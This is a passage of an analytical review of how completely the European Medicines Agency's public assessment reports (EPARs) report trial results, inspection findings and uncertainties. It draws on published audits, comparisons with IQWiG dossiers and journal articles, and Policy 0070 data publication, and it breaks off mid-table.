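The most detailed count covers orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. *Clinical evidence for orphan medicinal products* (Picavet, Cassiman and colleagues, 2013) examined all 64 that the EU had authorised by 1 July 2012. The regulator had identified 117 trials or other studies as the main evidence for them. The researchers used COMPASS, a checklist they had developed for this purpose, which covers a study's design and, separately, how well the EPAR reports it. One researcher rated every medicine, a second independently rated a random sample of 29, and they resolved disagreements by discussion.

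The analysis had to exclude nine of the 117 studies because the EPARs contained too little information about them. Eight consisted of reports from the scientific literature and one of patient registry data, rather than ordinary company trials. An assessor may see less need to describe an article that anyone can look up. But for three uses of a medicine, literature reports were the only main evidence, and readers could not appraise that evidence from the EPAR alone.

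The other 108 studies covered 59 medicines. The counts show an uneven pattern.

| Item in the EPAR | Studies, out of 108 |
|---|---|
| The treatment given | 107 |
| The main endpoints | 101 |
| The criteria for choosing patients | 100 |
| Exact p-values | 73 |
| A hypothesis stated in advance | 71 |
| Age, sex and similar details of the patients | 70 |
| Possible bias or confounding | 45 |
| The estimated result for every primary and secondary endpoint | 39 |
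| A measure of variability for every primary and secondary endpoint | 15 |

Assessors nearly always described what the company had set out to do, but they were much less consistent in reporting what it found. The last two rows set a demanding standard, since a trial can have a dozen secondary endpoints and an assessor may reasonably skip the minor ones. It is more worrying that for 34 studies, almost a third, the EPAR gave no measure of variability for any endpoint. Without a standard deviation, confidence interval or similar measure, a reader told of an average improvement of five points can't tell how much the results varied or how far chance could have moved them.

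The EPARs also did not explain the method of randomisation for 43 of the 70 randomised studies. For 19 of the 108 studies, the raters found too few details to judge whether the statistical analysis was appropriate. As Picavet and colleagues point out, EPARs have no page limit, so lack of space does not excuse these omissions as it might in a journal article.

Their study is a limited guide to EPARs in general because it includes no medicines for common diseases. It pools reports from different years, so it cannot show whether reporting improved. Its main purpose was to judge the evidence for orphan medicines. The researchers assumed that the EPARs reflected the companies' files well enough for that, but they also found that many were incomplete.

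In *The evidence base for psychotropic drugs approved by the European Medicines Agency*, Erhel, Scanff and Naudet (2020) found the same gaps when they tried to use the reported numbers. They surveyed every EPAR for an adult psychiatric or addiction medicine and examined 27 approvals, covering 13 drugs, from 1996 to 2016. For each trial they wanted to calculate Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Researchers can use *d* to combine trials that used different rating scales, but an EPAR that gives only the averages is of little use for calculating it.

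Seven EPARs contained everything the researchers needed. In 18 others, they counted 89 trials without enough data for a direct calculation. The paper gives a total of 137 eligible trials, but its breakdown adds up to 154. With either total, more than half of the trials lacked enough data.

They then asked EMA for the companies' reports on all 89. A year after the agency had confirmed the last request, they had received 19. They could include 99 of 136 trials in their pooled analysis by using those reports, some data from earlier work on one drug, and estimates calculated from p-values and patient numbers. They could not calculate effects for the other 37, about a quarter of the total. The median effect against placebo was 0.28, closer to small than to medium, but nobody outside EMA and the companies can tell whether the missing trials would raise or lower it.

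Erhel and colleagues also found that for nine of 26 approvals, the company had included an established medicine in a trial alongside the new one and a placebo, but the EPAR did not compare the two medicines. A list of trial details would miss this omission. The assessors described the established medicine as a check that the trial could detect an effect, which is a legitimate use, and these trials may have been too small to rank the two medicines. But a psychiatrist choosing between them would want the comparison, and the trials had already produced data for it.

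Half of these approvals date from 2008 or earlier, and the test was strict, because an EPAR can explain a decision well without giving every standard deviation. But together with the orphan audit, the study shows that the missing numbers forced researchers who wanted to check the regulator's judgement to ask for other documents, which they usually did not get within a year.

### Biosimilars as a test of consistency

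A biosimilar is a close copy of a biological medicine, such as an antibody, that has lost its patent protection. Living cells make these molecules, so no copy is exact, and the company has to show that the differences do not matter. Biosimilars suit an audit well because several companies often copy the same original, so the regulator answers nearly the same question each time. Large differences between the reports are therefore hard to attribute to the medicines.

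*An update on the clinical evidence that supports biosimilar approvals in Europe* (Mielke, Jilma and colleagues, 2018) compared the EPARs for all 37 biosimilars then approved, which came from 23 applications. Much of the argument in these reports depends on the equivalence margin, the largest difference between the results for copy and original that still counts as equivalent. A wide margin makes equivalence easier to show, so a reader needs to know why the company chose its margin. The EPARs usually stated the margin but often did not justify it.

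Some reports also lacked the assumptions behind the sample size. The report on Cyltezo, a copy of the arthritis drug adalimumab, mentioned that the company had re-estimated its sample size but not how. Reports differed in how they dealt with switching patients from the original drug to the copy. The researchers could not tell whether the differences had scientific reasons or depended on who had written the report.

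Mielke worked at the drug company Novartis, and the paper gives an industry reason for wanting more detail, which is that companies cannot learn from a rival's new trial design if the EPAR does not explain it. The paper recommends a reporting guideline for EPARs like CONSORT, the checklist that medical journals use for randomised trials. Its draft for biosimilars covers a study's planning, results and conclusions, including any remaining uncertainty. Nearly every item comes with a good example from an existing EPAR, so EMA could hardly object that such detail was impractical or confidential.

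In *Type and Extent of Information on (Potentially Critical) Quality Attributes*, Alsamil, Giezen and colleagues (2021) examined the laboratory evidence in EPARs published between April 2017 and February 2020 for seven biosimilar copies of adalimumab. Such evidence matters more for a biosimilar than for most medicines. They used a checklist of 77 quality attributes, which are measurable properties of the molecule, such as its amino acid sequence or how strongly it binds to its target. They classed 31 as potentially critical because a change in them could affect how the medicine works in patients.

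The most complete report covered 58 of the 77 attributes, and the least complete covered 27. Coverage of the 31 critical attributes was better and more even, with each report including between 20 and 27. Twelve of the 13 critical functional attributes, which describe what the antibody does, appeared in all seven reports, compared with four of the 18 critical structural ones. Prioritizing function is sensible because it is closer to what happens in a patient.

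The assessors gave a verdict, such as "similar" or a minor difference, for about four in five of the attributes they mentioned. They gave the test results behind it for only 1% of the structural attributes and 9% of the functional ones. One exception was the copy MSB11022, in which a certain type of sugar chain made up 1.9–2.5% of the total, compared with 5.3–12.0% in the original. The assessors called this a minor difference. That may well be right, and Alsamil and colleagues cite studies in which such differences had no effect on how the body handles the drug. Because the figures were published, specialists can judge for themselves whether the difference is minor, which they can't do from the EPARs for most attributes.

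### A gap in the report or a gap in the assessment

All these audits measure the published text. If an item is missing from an EPAR, the company may never have supplied it, the assessors may have had it but not examined it, or they may have examined it carefully and left it out. Alsamil and colleagues say of their own results that a quality attribute missing from an EPAR may still have been part of the company's submission and the regulator's assessment.

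The third explanation is often plausible. Assessors condense their technical reports for the EPAR, so when an auditor finds no account of the randomisation method, the assessors may have cut it. In other cases the gap is in the company's own case, as seems to have happened with Erelzi, a copy of the anti-inflammatory drug etanercept. Mielke and colleagues' table records no justification for the equivalence margin in Erelzi's EPAR, and in that EPAR the assessors themselves criticised the margin as too wide and "not sufficiently justified". They accepted the result because the difference between the two medicines fell well inside a stricter margin.

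Some of the checklists blur the distinction further. The orphan audit has a single category, "No / Not reported", for 79 studies in which the raters found no endpoint on quality of life. Some of those trials probably did not measure it, while others may have measured it without the EPAR mentioning it. The category therefore combines possible gaps in the company's research with possible gaps in the regulator's writing. Picavet and colleagues warn that missing information can lead readers to conclude, wrongly, that a study was badly designed, and their own figures on trial quality could mislead readers in the same way.

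A tick on a checklist can also mislead, because an item may be present in an EPAR but wrong. Mielke and colleagues looked for each trial's EU registration number, which readers can use to find the trial in the public register. The number was often missing, and when present it was often incorrect, as in the reports on Cyltezo, Movymia and Inhixa. An auditor who checked only that a number was present would have passed all three reports. Similarly, an assessor who mentions "possible bias" in one empty sentence can get the same mark as one who analyses it for a page.

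A researcher has to compare the EPAR with another record of the same trial, such as the company's study report, to tell poor assessment from poor reporting. An audit of the EPAR alone can still show what readers can check. That is often what matters to doctors and health insurers, because they have to rely on the decision whether or not the assessors did careful work that the EPAR leaves out.

### The project with health technology assessors

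Health technology assessment (HTA) bodies are among the most demanding readers of EPARs. They advise health systems on whether to pay for a medicine, so they need to know how it compares with existing treatments. In February 2010 EMA and EUnetHTA, the European network of these bodies, began a two-year project to make the reports more useful for this work. The idea came from the Pharmaceutical Forum, a group that included member states, EU institutions, industry, health professionals and patients.

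The partners drew up a checklist to make reporting more uniform. Picavet and colleagues mention it as a response to the kind of gaps they had found. EMA then revised the template for its assessment reports. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medicines regulation, the new structure called for much more specific data in each study summary. It included a standard table of the main efficacy results. EMA's *Health technology assessment bodies* credits the project with a series of improvements to the template.

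EMA and EUnetHTA each reviewed the EPARs for a small set of recent medicines to see whether assessors were using the new template. PMLive's *Updated EMA reports better suited to HTA needs* describes the results for ten products. Compliance was high overall, and most reports included the efficacy table. The partners concluded that "it can be assumed that the quality of the documents has been improved."

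The organisations that had designed the template also checked its success, using only ten reports. They measured whether assessors filled in the new parts but did not test whether those parts helped HTA bodies reach better or faster decisions, so that benefit is only assumed.

The partners still wanted clearer critical discussion of the choice of patients, the comparator, the length of the trial and the endpoints. They said some of this was in the reports, but not visible or thorough enough. They also asked for special attention to dose recommendations, contraindications, warnings and interactions, according to PMLive. Ten years earlier, in 2004, Prescrire had complained that readers learned almost nothing of the experts' misgivings. A template can make an assessor fill in a table of results, but it is much harder to make someone explain why a twelve-month trial was long enough, or why a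 placebo was an acceptable comparator when other treatments existed.

### Whether newer reports are fuller

There is fairly strong evidence that newer reports are better organised. The agency adopted a common format between 1998 and 2000, added the efficacy table after the EUnetHTA project, and later added the effects table. Mielke and colleagues found that the newer biosimilar reports were in most cases more structured and detailed than the first ones, from 2006 and 2007. Nearly all the newer ones had a summary table of the phase III results, which made information quicker to find. This comparison was the researchers' impression rather than a score, but they had read the whole series.

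Their data on equivalence margins allow a firmer comparison. Nineteen of the 23 applications included an efficacy trial that compared the copy with the original. None of the EPARs for the nine products approved before 2016 justified the margin in enough detail for an outsider to re-derive it, while five of the ten EPARs for products approved in 2016 and 2017 did. This is a clear improvement on an item that matters a good deal to statisticians, but four of the other five later EPARs gave no justification at all.

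The adalimumab reports also varied in how much they covered, although all seven came after the template revision and concerned copies of the same antibody, assessed against the same standards. The fullest covered more than twice as many quality attributes as the thinnest. Age cannot explain much of the variation, since the first and last reports were less than three years apart. Alsamil and colleagues suggest that it came from who wrote the reports, because Rapporteurs and Co-Rapporteurs from 11 member states had worked on the seven assessments. If so, a template alone will not make the reports consistent. EMA would also need someone to compare each draft with earlier reports on similar products before publishing it.

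The orphan and psychiatric audits provide little evidence about the trend, because neither breaks down its figures on missing data by year and both cover mostly reports that the agency wrote before the revised template. They don't establish whether a third of today's EPARs on rare diseases still lack any measure of variability or whether the problem has gone. The newest report in any of these audits dates from February 2020, five years before EMA issued its current template. An assessor who follows that template's advice to be selective may write a more readable report that scores worse on a checklist.

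## Comparisons with trial reports, journal articles and inspections

Researchers can settle some of the questions that audits leave open by comparing documents about the same trials. They choose a set of trials, list the outcomes that matter to patients, and search for each outcome in every document. Then they count how many outcomes each document reports completely. If the company's own trial report gives the number of deaths and a public account doesn't, someone left an existing figure out of the public account.

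This kind of comparison can also show whether the missing results were worse than the published ones, which a checklist can't do because a missing result gets the same mark whether it was good or bad.

*Why clinical study reports really matter* (Köhler and Wieseler, 2018) describes a trial of two diabetes medicines, linagliptin and glimepiride. An article in *The Lancet* reported that fewer patients on linagliptin had episodes of low blood sugar, which suggested it was the better choice. The Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), Germany's main HTA body, also had the company's clinical study report, and found that almost all the episodes had occurred in the first 12 weeks. During those weeks, patients on glimepiride had their doses raised to reach a strict blood sugar target, while those on linagliptin took a fixed dose and had no such target. The difference might therefore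 have come from the dosing schedule rather than the medicines. IQWiG concluded that the trial gave no convincing evidence of an added benefit. The article's count of patients may have been accurate, but readers needed to know when the episodes occurred to interpret it.

### EPARs against German assessments

IQWiG's staff also carried out the comparison most relevant to EPARs. Since 2011, a company that launches a new medicine in Germany has had to submit a dossier of all the available evidence that it is better than standard care. IQWiG assesses the dossier within three months and publishes the result (Köhler and Christoph, 2021). Most of the dossier is public too. The clinical study reports in it are not, but IQWiG may publish data from them.

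In the *BMJ* in 2015, Köhler and colleagues compared these German documents with EPARs, journal articles and entries in trial registries, the public databases where companies list their trials and sometimes post results. They used 15 of the 27 dossiers that IQWiG had assessed between January 2011 and February 2013. The 15 dossiers covered 22 trials. For each trial, they checked whether each source completely reported eight items on methods and 11 on results. Three of the results items described the patients at the start of the trial, and the other eight were outcomes that matter to patients. *Study Claims German Dossier Requirements Could Improve Open Access to Trial Data* (Mezher, 2015) gives the figures for each source.

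| Source | Methods items reported completely | Results items reported completely |
|---|---|---|
| German documents | About 90% | About 90% |
| Journal articles | 67% | 41% |
| EPARs | About half | Less than a third |
| Registry entries | Less than half | About a fifth |
| The last three combined | 75% | 52% |

EPARs did worse than journal articles on both measures, although the assessors had the companies' full reports and no page limit. One likely reason is that an article describes a single trial, while an EPAR has to cover the whole application, including manufacturing and animal studies. Many medical journals also ask authors to follow the CONSORT checklist, which has no equivalent for EPARs. The combined figures are higher than those for any one source, so the sources partly fill each other's gaps, but someone who read all three would still have missed almost half of the results.

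The gap was much wider when the EU had approved a medicine for only some of the patients in its trials. Doctors then need the results for the approved group, because the average for all patients may mislead. The three conventional sources together completely reported 11% of the results items for such groups, compared with 71% in the German documents. For the outcomes that matter to patients, the figures were 5% and 70%. This is a serious weakness in EPARs, because the EPAR is where the regulator explains why it restricted the use. The Leqembi report did give separate results for the approved group, but the restriction was the central question in that medicine's re-examination.

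These figures need some caution. The researchers worked for IQWiG, the institute whose documents came out best, and it writes those documents to answer much the same questions as the researchers asked. Fifteen medicines is also a small sample. Many of the EPARs probably date from before EMA's template revision took full effect, so newer ones may do better. EPARs also serve a different purpose, because the assessors must decide whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, not whether it is better than other treatments. That might excuse a missing comparison with another treatment, but it is a poor excuse for missing results from the trials on which the decision rests.

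### What the companies' own reports contain

*Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013), an earlier IQWiG study, examined 101 trials for which companies had given the institute full clinical study reports. It compared those reports with journal articles and registry entries. Its percentages show how much information the companies' reports hold, but they can't show how complete EPARs are because the study didn't examine any.

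The trials tested medicines for six conditions, mainly depression and diabetes, and involved nearly 70,000 patients. The researchers tracked 1,080 outcomes and counted an outcome as complete only if someone else could use the figures in a pooled analysis. For an event such as a stroke, a document had to give the number and percentage of patients affected in each group. For a score, it had to give the size of the effect and a measure of its precision.

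| Type of outcome | Complete in clinical study reports | Complete in articles and registries combined |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 86% | 39% |
| Deaths | 100% | 53% |
| Clinical events, such as strokes | 91% | 32% |
| Symptoms | 78% | 30% |
| Quality of life | 57% | 20% |
| Serious adverse events | 88% | 51% |
| Withdrawals because of adverse events | 91% | 72% |
| Adverse events of special interest for the disease | 84% | 27% |

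Fifteen of the trials had no public report at all, which explains part of the difference. Even without those trials, the public sources reported only 45% of outcomes completely, while the companies' reports did so for 87%. Most of the incomplete outcomes were missing altogether. More trials became public over the years, but for trials reported after 1995 the share of outcomes with complete public data stayed just below half.

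The sample was not random, because companies had supplied the reports voluntarily and had not supplied full reports for 167 other trials that IQWiG had considered. Wieseler and colleagues also did not examine how often the extra data would have changed anyone's view of a medicine.

The first column of the table is more useful for EPARs, because assessors receive clinical study reports for the trials in an application. Those reports usually contain full figures on deaths, serious harms and clinical events, so if an EPAR lacks such a figure, the assessors probably had it and left it out. But even the companies' reports were incomplete for 43% of quality-of-life outcomes, so some of the quality-of-life gaps in the orphan audit may have started with the companies. This is only an inference, since 45 of the 101 trials took place after the medicine was on the market and EMA may never have assessed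 them.

Neither IQWiG study measured whether the missing results were less favourable than the published ones. Rohner, Grabik and colleagues (2017) measured this for one group of medicines, which raise the number of red blood cells in cancer patients with anaemia. They worked under a cooperation agreement with EMA. They found 94 trials, and EMA had documents for 17 of them, with a median length of 1,825 pages.

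These documents reported 180 outcomes of interest, of which 53 were not public. The public figures for 80 of the other 127 differed in some way from those in the documents. The differences had little effect on the overall results and often had innocent causes, such as a different length of follow-up.

The unpublished results on quality of life mattered far more. On one scale of anaemia symptoms, the researchers took four points as the smallest difference that matters to a patient. The published data showed an average benefit of 5.51 points, but six unpublished comparisons showed an average of only 0.20. Including all the data reduced the benefit to 3.21 points, below the threshold. The published benefit on two related scales was already too small to matter.

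A doctor who relied on the journals would therefore have thought that these medicines made patients feel noticeably better, while EMA held evidence that they might not. Rohner and colleagues did not check whether the relevant EPARs mentioned the missing results, so the study doesn't show whether EPARs would have corrected that impression. Assessors also can't summarise reports they haven't received, and EMA had documents for only 18% of the trials.

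### What inspectors find and journals leave out

All these comparisons rely on the company's data being accurate. A clinical study report can be complete and still be wrong if a hospital invented patients or a laboratory mishandled samples. Regulators look for such problems through good clinical practice (GCP) inspections, which check on site whether a trial was run properly and its data can be trusted. In the EU, these usually take place after the trial has ended and the company has applied for authorisation. At least two inspectors from different countries visit hospitals, laboratories or the company itself. Some visits are routine, and others follow a specific concern about the application.

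Inspectors grade each problem as minor, major or critical. A critical finding is one that harms patients' rights, safety or wellbeing, or the quality of the data, and EMA regards it as totally unacceptable. EMA does not routinely publish the inspectors' reports, so outsiders usually learn about an inspection only if the EPAR mentions it.

Terré, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature*, searched EPARs for these mentions. They wanted cases in which inspectors had found problems, so they took all 285 EPARs published up to 1 April 2024 for applications that had ended in refusal or withdrawal. Of these, 57 mentioned a GCP inspection, and those 57 referred to 74 studies. The researchers found at least one publication for 58 of the studies, which gave them 61 publications to compare with the EPARs,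 mostly journal articles and a few conference abstracts.

Only one of the 61 publications mentioned the inspection findings. It reported a trial of naproxcinod, a medicine for osteoarthritis, and stated that the researchers had excluded one site because of "quality issues". According to the EPAR, staff at the site had failed to obtain informed consent, and the site had recruited its own personnel or their associates as patients.

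Timing could explain many of the omissions, because 47 of the 61 publications appeared before the EPAR. But in at least eight of those cases, the inspection had taken place before publication. Journals can also correct an article years later, and the researchers found no correction, retraction or expression of concern about any of the inspections.

For 26 of the publications, covering 24 studies, the EPAR stated that the inspection findings cast doubt on the reliability of the data. None of the 26 mentioned the inspection. Six had appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and two in *The Lancet*. The 26 had a median of 135 citations each, and a median of five citations in meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials. The doubtful data may therefore have influenced conclusions beyond the original articles.

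One of the six *New England Journal of Medicine* articles, from 2011, reported a trial of Fluad Paediatric, an influenza vaccine for infants and children. The inspectors made three critical findings and several major ones, and recommended that EMA not accept the trial's results. Some of the critical findings concerned the central laboratory that tested nasal swabs from every study centre, so these problems were not limited to a few centres.

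The EPAR also describes a site that vaccinated 152 children and reported no influenza-like illness in any of them over several months. In the trial as a whole, 1,114 of 4,702 children, or about 24%, had such an illness. Influenza spreads unevenly, so one site could have far fewer cases than average, but even in a mild season some of the 152 children should have had a fever and a cough. Whether the site invented its data or failed to record illness, its results could not show that the vaccine worked. The company had nevertheless included them in its analysis of efficacy, and the assessors took this as a sign that it had not supervised the data properly.

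A reader of the article would have had no reason to suspect any of this. According to Terré and colleagues, someone posted an online comment about the inspection, but the journal made no correction.

Inspection findings vary in how much they change a trial's results. For daprodustat, a medicine for anaemia in chronic kidney disease, EMA strongly suspected fraud at three sites of one trial. The assessors removed the 88 patients from those sites and used the corrected figures in the EPAR, but the main results barely changed. The problems mattered more for abaloparatide, an osteoporosis medicine. Inspectors judged the data from two Czech sites unreliable, and excluding them reduced the main study from 2,463 patients to 2,070. The remaining data no longer established that the medicine prevented fractures outside the spine. The estimate was a 26% reduction in risk, but the data were compatible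 with anything from a 62% reduction to a 43% increase. A short note on the daprodustat article would be enough, but doctors who prescribe abaloparatide based on the 2016 article in *JAMA* need to know that its result for fractures outside the spine depends on data the inspectors judged unreliable.

The pattern also appears in the United States. In 2015 Charles Seife examined 78 publications on trials in which the FDA had found serious breaches of good practice, and 96% of the publications did not mention the breaches. Nobody has a clear duty to tell the journals. Regulators have already published their own reports and have no formal role in correcting articles. The companies and authors know about the findings but have an interest in keeping quiet. Terré and colleagues suggest that systematic reviewers should routinely search for regulators' assessments and inspection reports. That seems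 sensible, and it would let reviewers use EPARs without waiting for journals to change their procedures.

### How unevenly EPARs report inspections

EPARs were far more informative than the journals, but they were often vague about what the inspectors had found.

| What the EPAR told readers | EPARs, out of 57 |
|---|---|
| No grade for the findings (critical, major or minor) | 26 |
| No number of findings | 39 |
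| At least one critical finding | 20 |
| The findings made the data from at least one study unreliable | 28 |
| The findings did not make the data unreliable | 19 |
| Too little detail to tell | 10 |

Only six of the 20 EPARs that mentioned critical findings reported how many there were. Some concluded that the data were reliable despite the critical findings. That conclusion can be sound, because a critical finding may concern the treatment of patients, such as a missing consent form, without affecting the results. But readers can't assess the conclusion if the EPAR doesn't describe the finding.

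EMA's rules do not require an EPAR to mention an inspection, though assessors usually mention one when it affects the committee's opinion. If an EPAR doesn't mention an inspection, readers can't tell whether inspectors found no serious problems or never visited. For the same reason, the 57 reports can't show how often EMA inspects trials.

The inspectors' reports would fill these gaps, and EMA's policy on access to documents makes them available on request. The researchers sent their first request on 4 December 2024 and had received no answer by 12 September 2025, more than nine months later. In practice, therefore, an outsider who wants to know what the inspectors found at a particular hospital has to rely on what the assessors chose to include.

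The study covers no authorised medicines. Terré and colleagues think the trials behind those are probably sounder, so their sample may exaggerate how common serious problems are. It may also make EPARs look more candid about inspections than they usually are. When the committee refuses a medicine because it distrusts the data, the assessors have to explain why. Reports on withdrawn applications may also still contain objections that assessors would have edited out before an authorisation. The researchers found no earlier study that systematically collected inspection findings from EPARs, and they want the work extended to authorised medicines.

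The EU may also authorise a medicine it once refused. It authorised tofacitinib, an arthritis medicine in the sample, after a later application. Doctors outside the EU may already prescribe medicines that the EU has refused.

### Using Policy 0070 to check an EPAR

Since October 2016 outsiders have been able to make some of these comparisons themselves. Under a policy known as Policy 0070, EMA publishes the clinical data behind an application without waiting for a request. The European Medicines Agency's *Clinical data publication* lists what readers can expect to find:

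- the company's overview and summary of all its clinical evidence
- the clinical study report for each trial
- the protocol, which sets out how the company planned to run the trial
- a blank copy of the form used to record each patient's data
- documents on the statistical methods

Anyone with an EMA account can read these documents online or download them. With the protocol and statistical documents, a reader can check whether the company changed its main endpoint, whether the EPAR omits an outcome that the company measured, and whether the assessors' figures match the company's. For example, Leqembi's assessors thought that Eisai's method of handling patients who stopped treatment inflated the main result, and a reader could look up how Eisai had planned to handle those patients.

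In the policy's first year, EMA published 54 dossiers on 50 medicines. It suspended most of the work in December 2018 under its business continuity plans as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam. It made an exception for COVID-19 medicines from 2020, and in 2022 it published more than 200,000 pages on them, according to slides from the European Medicines Agency (2023). It later resumed publication for other medicines, but only for those with new active substances and opinions from September 2023 onwards. For most medicines that the committee assessed during the suspension, readers can therefore find an EPAR but no published trial reports to check it against.

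The scope is wider now. The European Medicines Agency's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers* (2025) states that, for opinions since May 2025, the policy covers all new applications for authorisation except those for biosimilars, generics and hybrids (products that rely partly on the data for an existing medicine). It also covers applications to give an existing medicine a new use or, for instance, a new strength or form. EMA aims to publish the documents within 120 days of the committee's opinion. *Clinical data publication* (Quigley, 2024) confirms that refused and withdrawn applications are included.

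The exclusion of biosimilars is unfortunate because Mielke and colleagues often could not find a justification of the equivalence margin in EPARs, and the protocol or statistical plan would be an obvious place to look for one. EMA published such documents for some biosimilars in the policy's first year. Readers must now request them individually, and Erhel and colleagues obtained few of the reports they wanted that way.

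The company also proposes redactions, as it does for the EPAR, and must remove details that could identify patients. EMA publishes the company's report on how it anonymised the data. Each redaction appears as a labelled box, so it is easy to spot.

The published version of a clinical study report still lacks some of the material that makes the full report so useful to an expert. IQWiG worked out when patients on glimepiride had episodes of low blood sugar by going through listings of individual patients' data, which companies remove before EMA publishes a report. Someone with only the published documents might have noticed that blood sugar fell rapidly in the first 12 weeks, but would have found it harder to show that the episodes happened during those weeks.

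Some evidence never reaches EMA. TranspariMED's *How HTA can improve access to information on medicines* (2018) quotes IQWiG staff on what the German documents would add even if EMA published every trial report it received. Many trials that companies send to EMA compare a medicine with a placebo. A company may later run a trial against an existing treatment and submit it in Germany when IQWiG reassesses the medicine. The German documents may also contain new analyses, missing from the original trial reports, of the patients for whom the medicine is approved. However, IQWiG does not normally assess orphan medicines, so the German documents help least with the medicines whose EPARs Picavet and colleagues found so incomplete.

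Policy 0070 does not cover inspection reports either. Readers can use a clinical study report to find results that an EPAR left out or figures it copied wrongly, but not to detect patients that a trial site invented, because those patients will be in the report too. Inspectors of the Fluad Paediatric trial found that the company's first dossier had misstated several points about the efficacy data. A reader who checked the EPAR against that dossier would have found a mismatch, but the EPAR would have been the more reliable document.

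## How clearly the reports explain uncertainty and reasons

An EPAR could report every trial result correctly without explaining how far the assessors trusted those results or why they accepted the remaining doubts. Since mid-2010, the template has had separate sections for uncertainties about a medicine's benefits and about its harms, so researchers can collect the assessors' stated doubts from hundreds of reports and compare them.

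### Eight hundred doubts about cancer medicines

*Uncertainties about the benefit-risk balance of oncology medicines* (Taams, Herberts and colleagues, 2024) examined the EPARs for 121 cancer medicines with new active substances that the EU authorised between 2011 and 2022. The research team included people from EMA and the Dutch Medicines Evaluation Board. One researcher read the uncertainty sections and extracted every passage that described a specific concern about the medicine in its approved use. The team then sorted the passages into categories and discussed the difficult ones until they agreed.

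They counted 800 uncertainties, with a median of 6 per medicine. Safety accounted for 51% of them and efficacy for 40%. Most of the rest concerned pharmacology, such as the best dose or interactions with other drugs. About two-thirds of all the uncertainties fell into four groups: particular side effects, the size of the benefit, safety in subgroups such as elderly patients, and efficacy in such subgroups.

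The number of doubts per medicine rose over the period, but only for efficacy.

| Year of authorisation | Medicines | All uncertainties, median (range) | Efficacy, median | Safety, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2014 | 33 | 4 (0–15) | 1 | 3 |
| 2015–2018 | 42 | 5 (1–18) | 2 | 3 |
| 2019–2022 | 46 | 7 (2–23) | 3 | 3 |

### Weaker evidence or franker reports

Taams and colleagues think the rise is probably "at least partly" a result of changes to the template, which led assessors to write longer, more detailed discussions. *New drugs* (2025), an editorial in Prescrire International, the English edition of the French bulletin, interprets the same figures as a sign that uncertainty about new medicines is growing, and asks whether faster access justifies it.

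There is some support for the bulletin's reading. Medicines with a conditional authorisation, which have less complete data, had a median of 7 uncertainties, compared with 5 for those with a standard one. Cell and gene therapies had a median of 8, and one of them, the lymphoma treatment Tecartus, had the highest count, 23. So the counts do vary with the strength of the evidence. Longer templates also do not easily explain why doubts about efficacy tripled while doubts about safety stayed level, since assessors have a section for each.

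Other figures suggest that the writing changed too. At least one of the early reports listed no uncertainties, while every report from 2019 onwards listed at least two. Every new cancer medicine reaches the market with open questions, so a count of zero mostly reflects what the assessors chose to write. The year of authorisation also still predicted the number of uncertainties after the researchers accounted for the type of medicine and authorisation, so a growing share of conditional authorisations or gene therapies can't explain the whole rise.

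Orphan medicines had about as many uncertainties as the others, even though trials in rare diseases are usually small. This is the hardest result to explain if the counts measure the strength of the evidence. Taams and colleagues suggest that assessors may find some doubts more acceptable when there are few patients to study, or may have a higher threshold for mentioning them. If that is right, the counts partly reflect what assessors expect of a company.

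Both explanations are probably true, but the study can't show how much each contributed. To find out, someone would have to rate the trials from each period against the same standard and compare the ratings with what the assessors wrote.

The count also does not measure how serious each doubt is. The EPAR for the lung cancer medicine Tabrecta mentions that its large tablets may be hard to swallow. The EPAR for Darzalex, a blood cancer medicine, states that its trial had no comparison group, so assessors could not directly compare the results with those of other treatments. Both passages count equally toward the total. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure importance and that the more detailed internal reports may contain further doubts.

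The counts at least show that assessors are willing to criticise the evidence. *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians* (Davis et al., 2023) likewise found that EMA had questioned the evidence of benefit for 31 of 32 cancer indications, although such doubts do not necessarily reach patients.

### Thirteen thousand sentences

Verweij and colleagues (2024), in *A Natural Language Processing Approach towards Harmonized Communication of Uncertainties*, looked at medicines for all diseases. They worked from the premise that the uncertainty sections can differ substantially in wording, length and detail, and that this may make them harder to understand. They wanted to find out which doubts recur, so that regulators could describe them more uniformly. Their method had six steps:

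1. They selected EPARs from July 2010 to the end of 2022 that covered a complete application and contained uncertainty sections. This gave them 553 reports, each on a different combination of active substance and use.
2. They extracted 13,105 sentences from those sections, or about 24 per report.
3. They used BERT, a language model, to turn each sentence into a long list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.
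4. They shortened the lists with a technique called UMAP, which tries to keep similar sentences close together.
5. They ran a program called DBSCAN, which looks for places where many sentences lie close to one another and treats each as a cluster.
6. They read the sentences in each of the 26 resulting clusters and gave each cluster a topic, except for two that they labelled as noise.

The clustering shows that 24 topics recur across hundreds of reports on very different medicines. EMA could therefore draft standard wording for the most common doubts without anticipating thousands of separate cases. The clustering did not measure how much the wording varies, although that variation was the reason for the study.

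Model wording would help only if it made assessors explain more. The computer groups sentences by meaning, so it could put a bare remark that few elderly patients took part together with a sentence that gives their number and describes a planned study. Both express the same doubt, but only the second is much use to a doctor. Assessors might also paste in an approved phrase instead of thinking about the particular medicine.

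### Four parts of a well-described doubt

Zafiropoulos, Pignatti and colleagues (2025), some of them EMA staff, tried to work out what a good description of uncertainty should contain in *A model structure for describing uncertainties in benefit-risk assessment*. They write that no detailed guidance exists on how to communicate uncertainties in an EPAR. The template tells assessors to describe the key uncertainties and gives examples, such as imprecise estimates or weaknesses in a trial's design, but it doesn't define "uncertainty" or explain how to describe one. A statement such as "overall survival is uncertain" therefore satisfies the template, even though readers can't tell why it is uncertain, by how much, or what anyone is doing about it.

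Researchers read the uncertainty sections of 64 EPARs on cancer medicines, published between 2011 and 2017, and identified 263 uncertainties. Assessors sometimes described what was missing, such as a randomised trial, sometimes described the consequence, such as unknown efficacy, and sometimes only asked for more data. The researchers revised their categories until every uncertainty fitted a structure with four elements, which they call Cause, Aspect, Type and Strategy (CATS).

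For example, in the 2015 EPAR for the cancer medicine Lenvima (lenvatinib), the assessors wrote, "Safety profiles in patients aged ≥75 years old are poorly characterised."

| Element | What readers need to know | What the Lenvima sentence gives |
|---|---|---|
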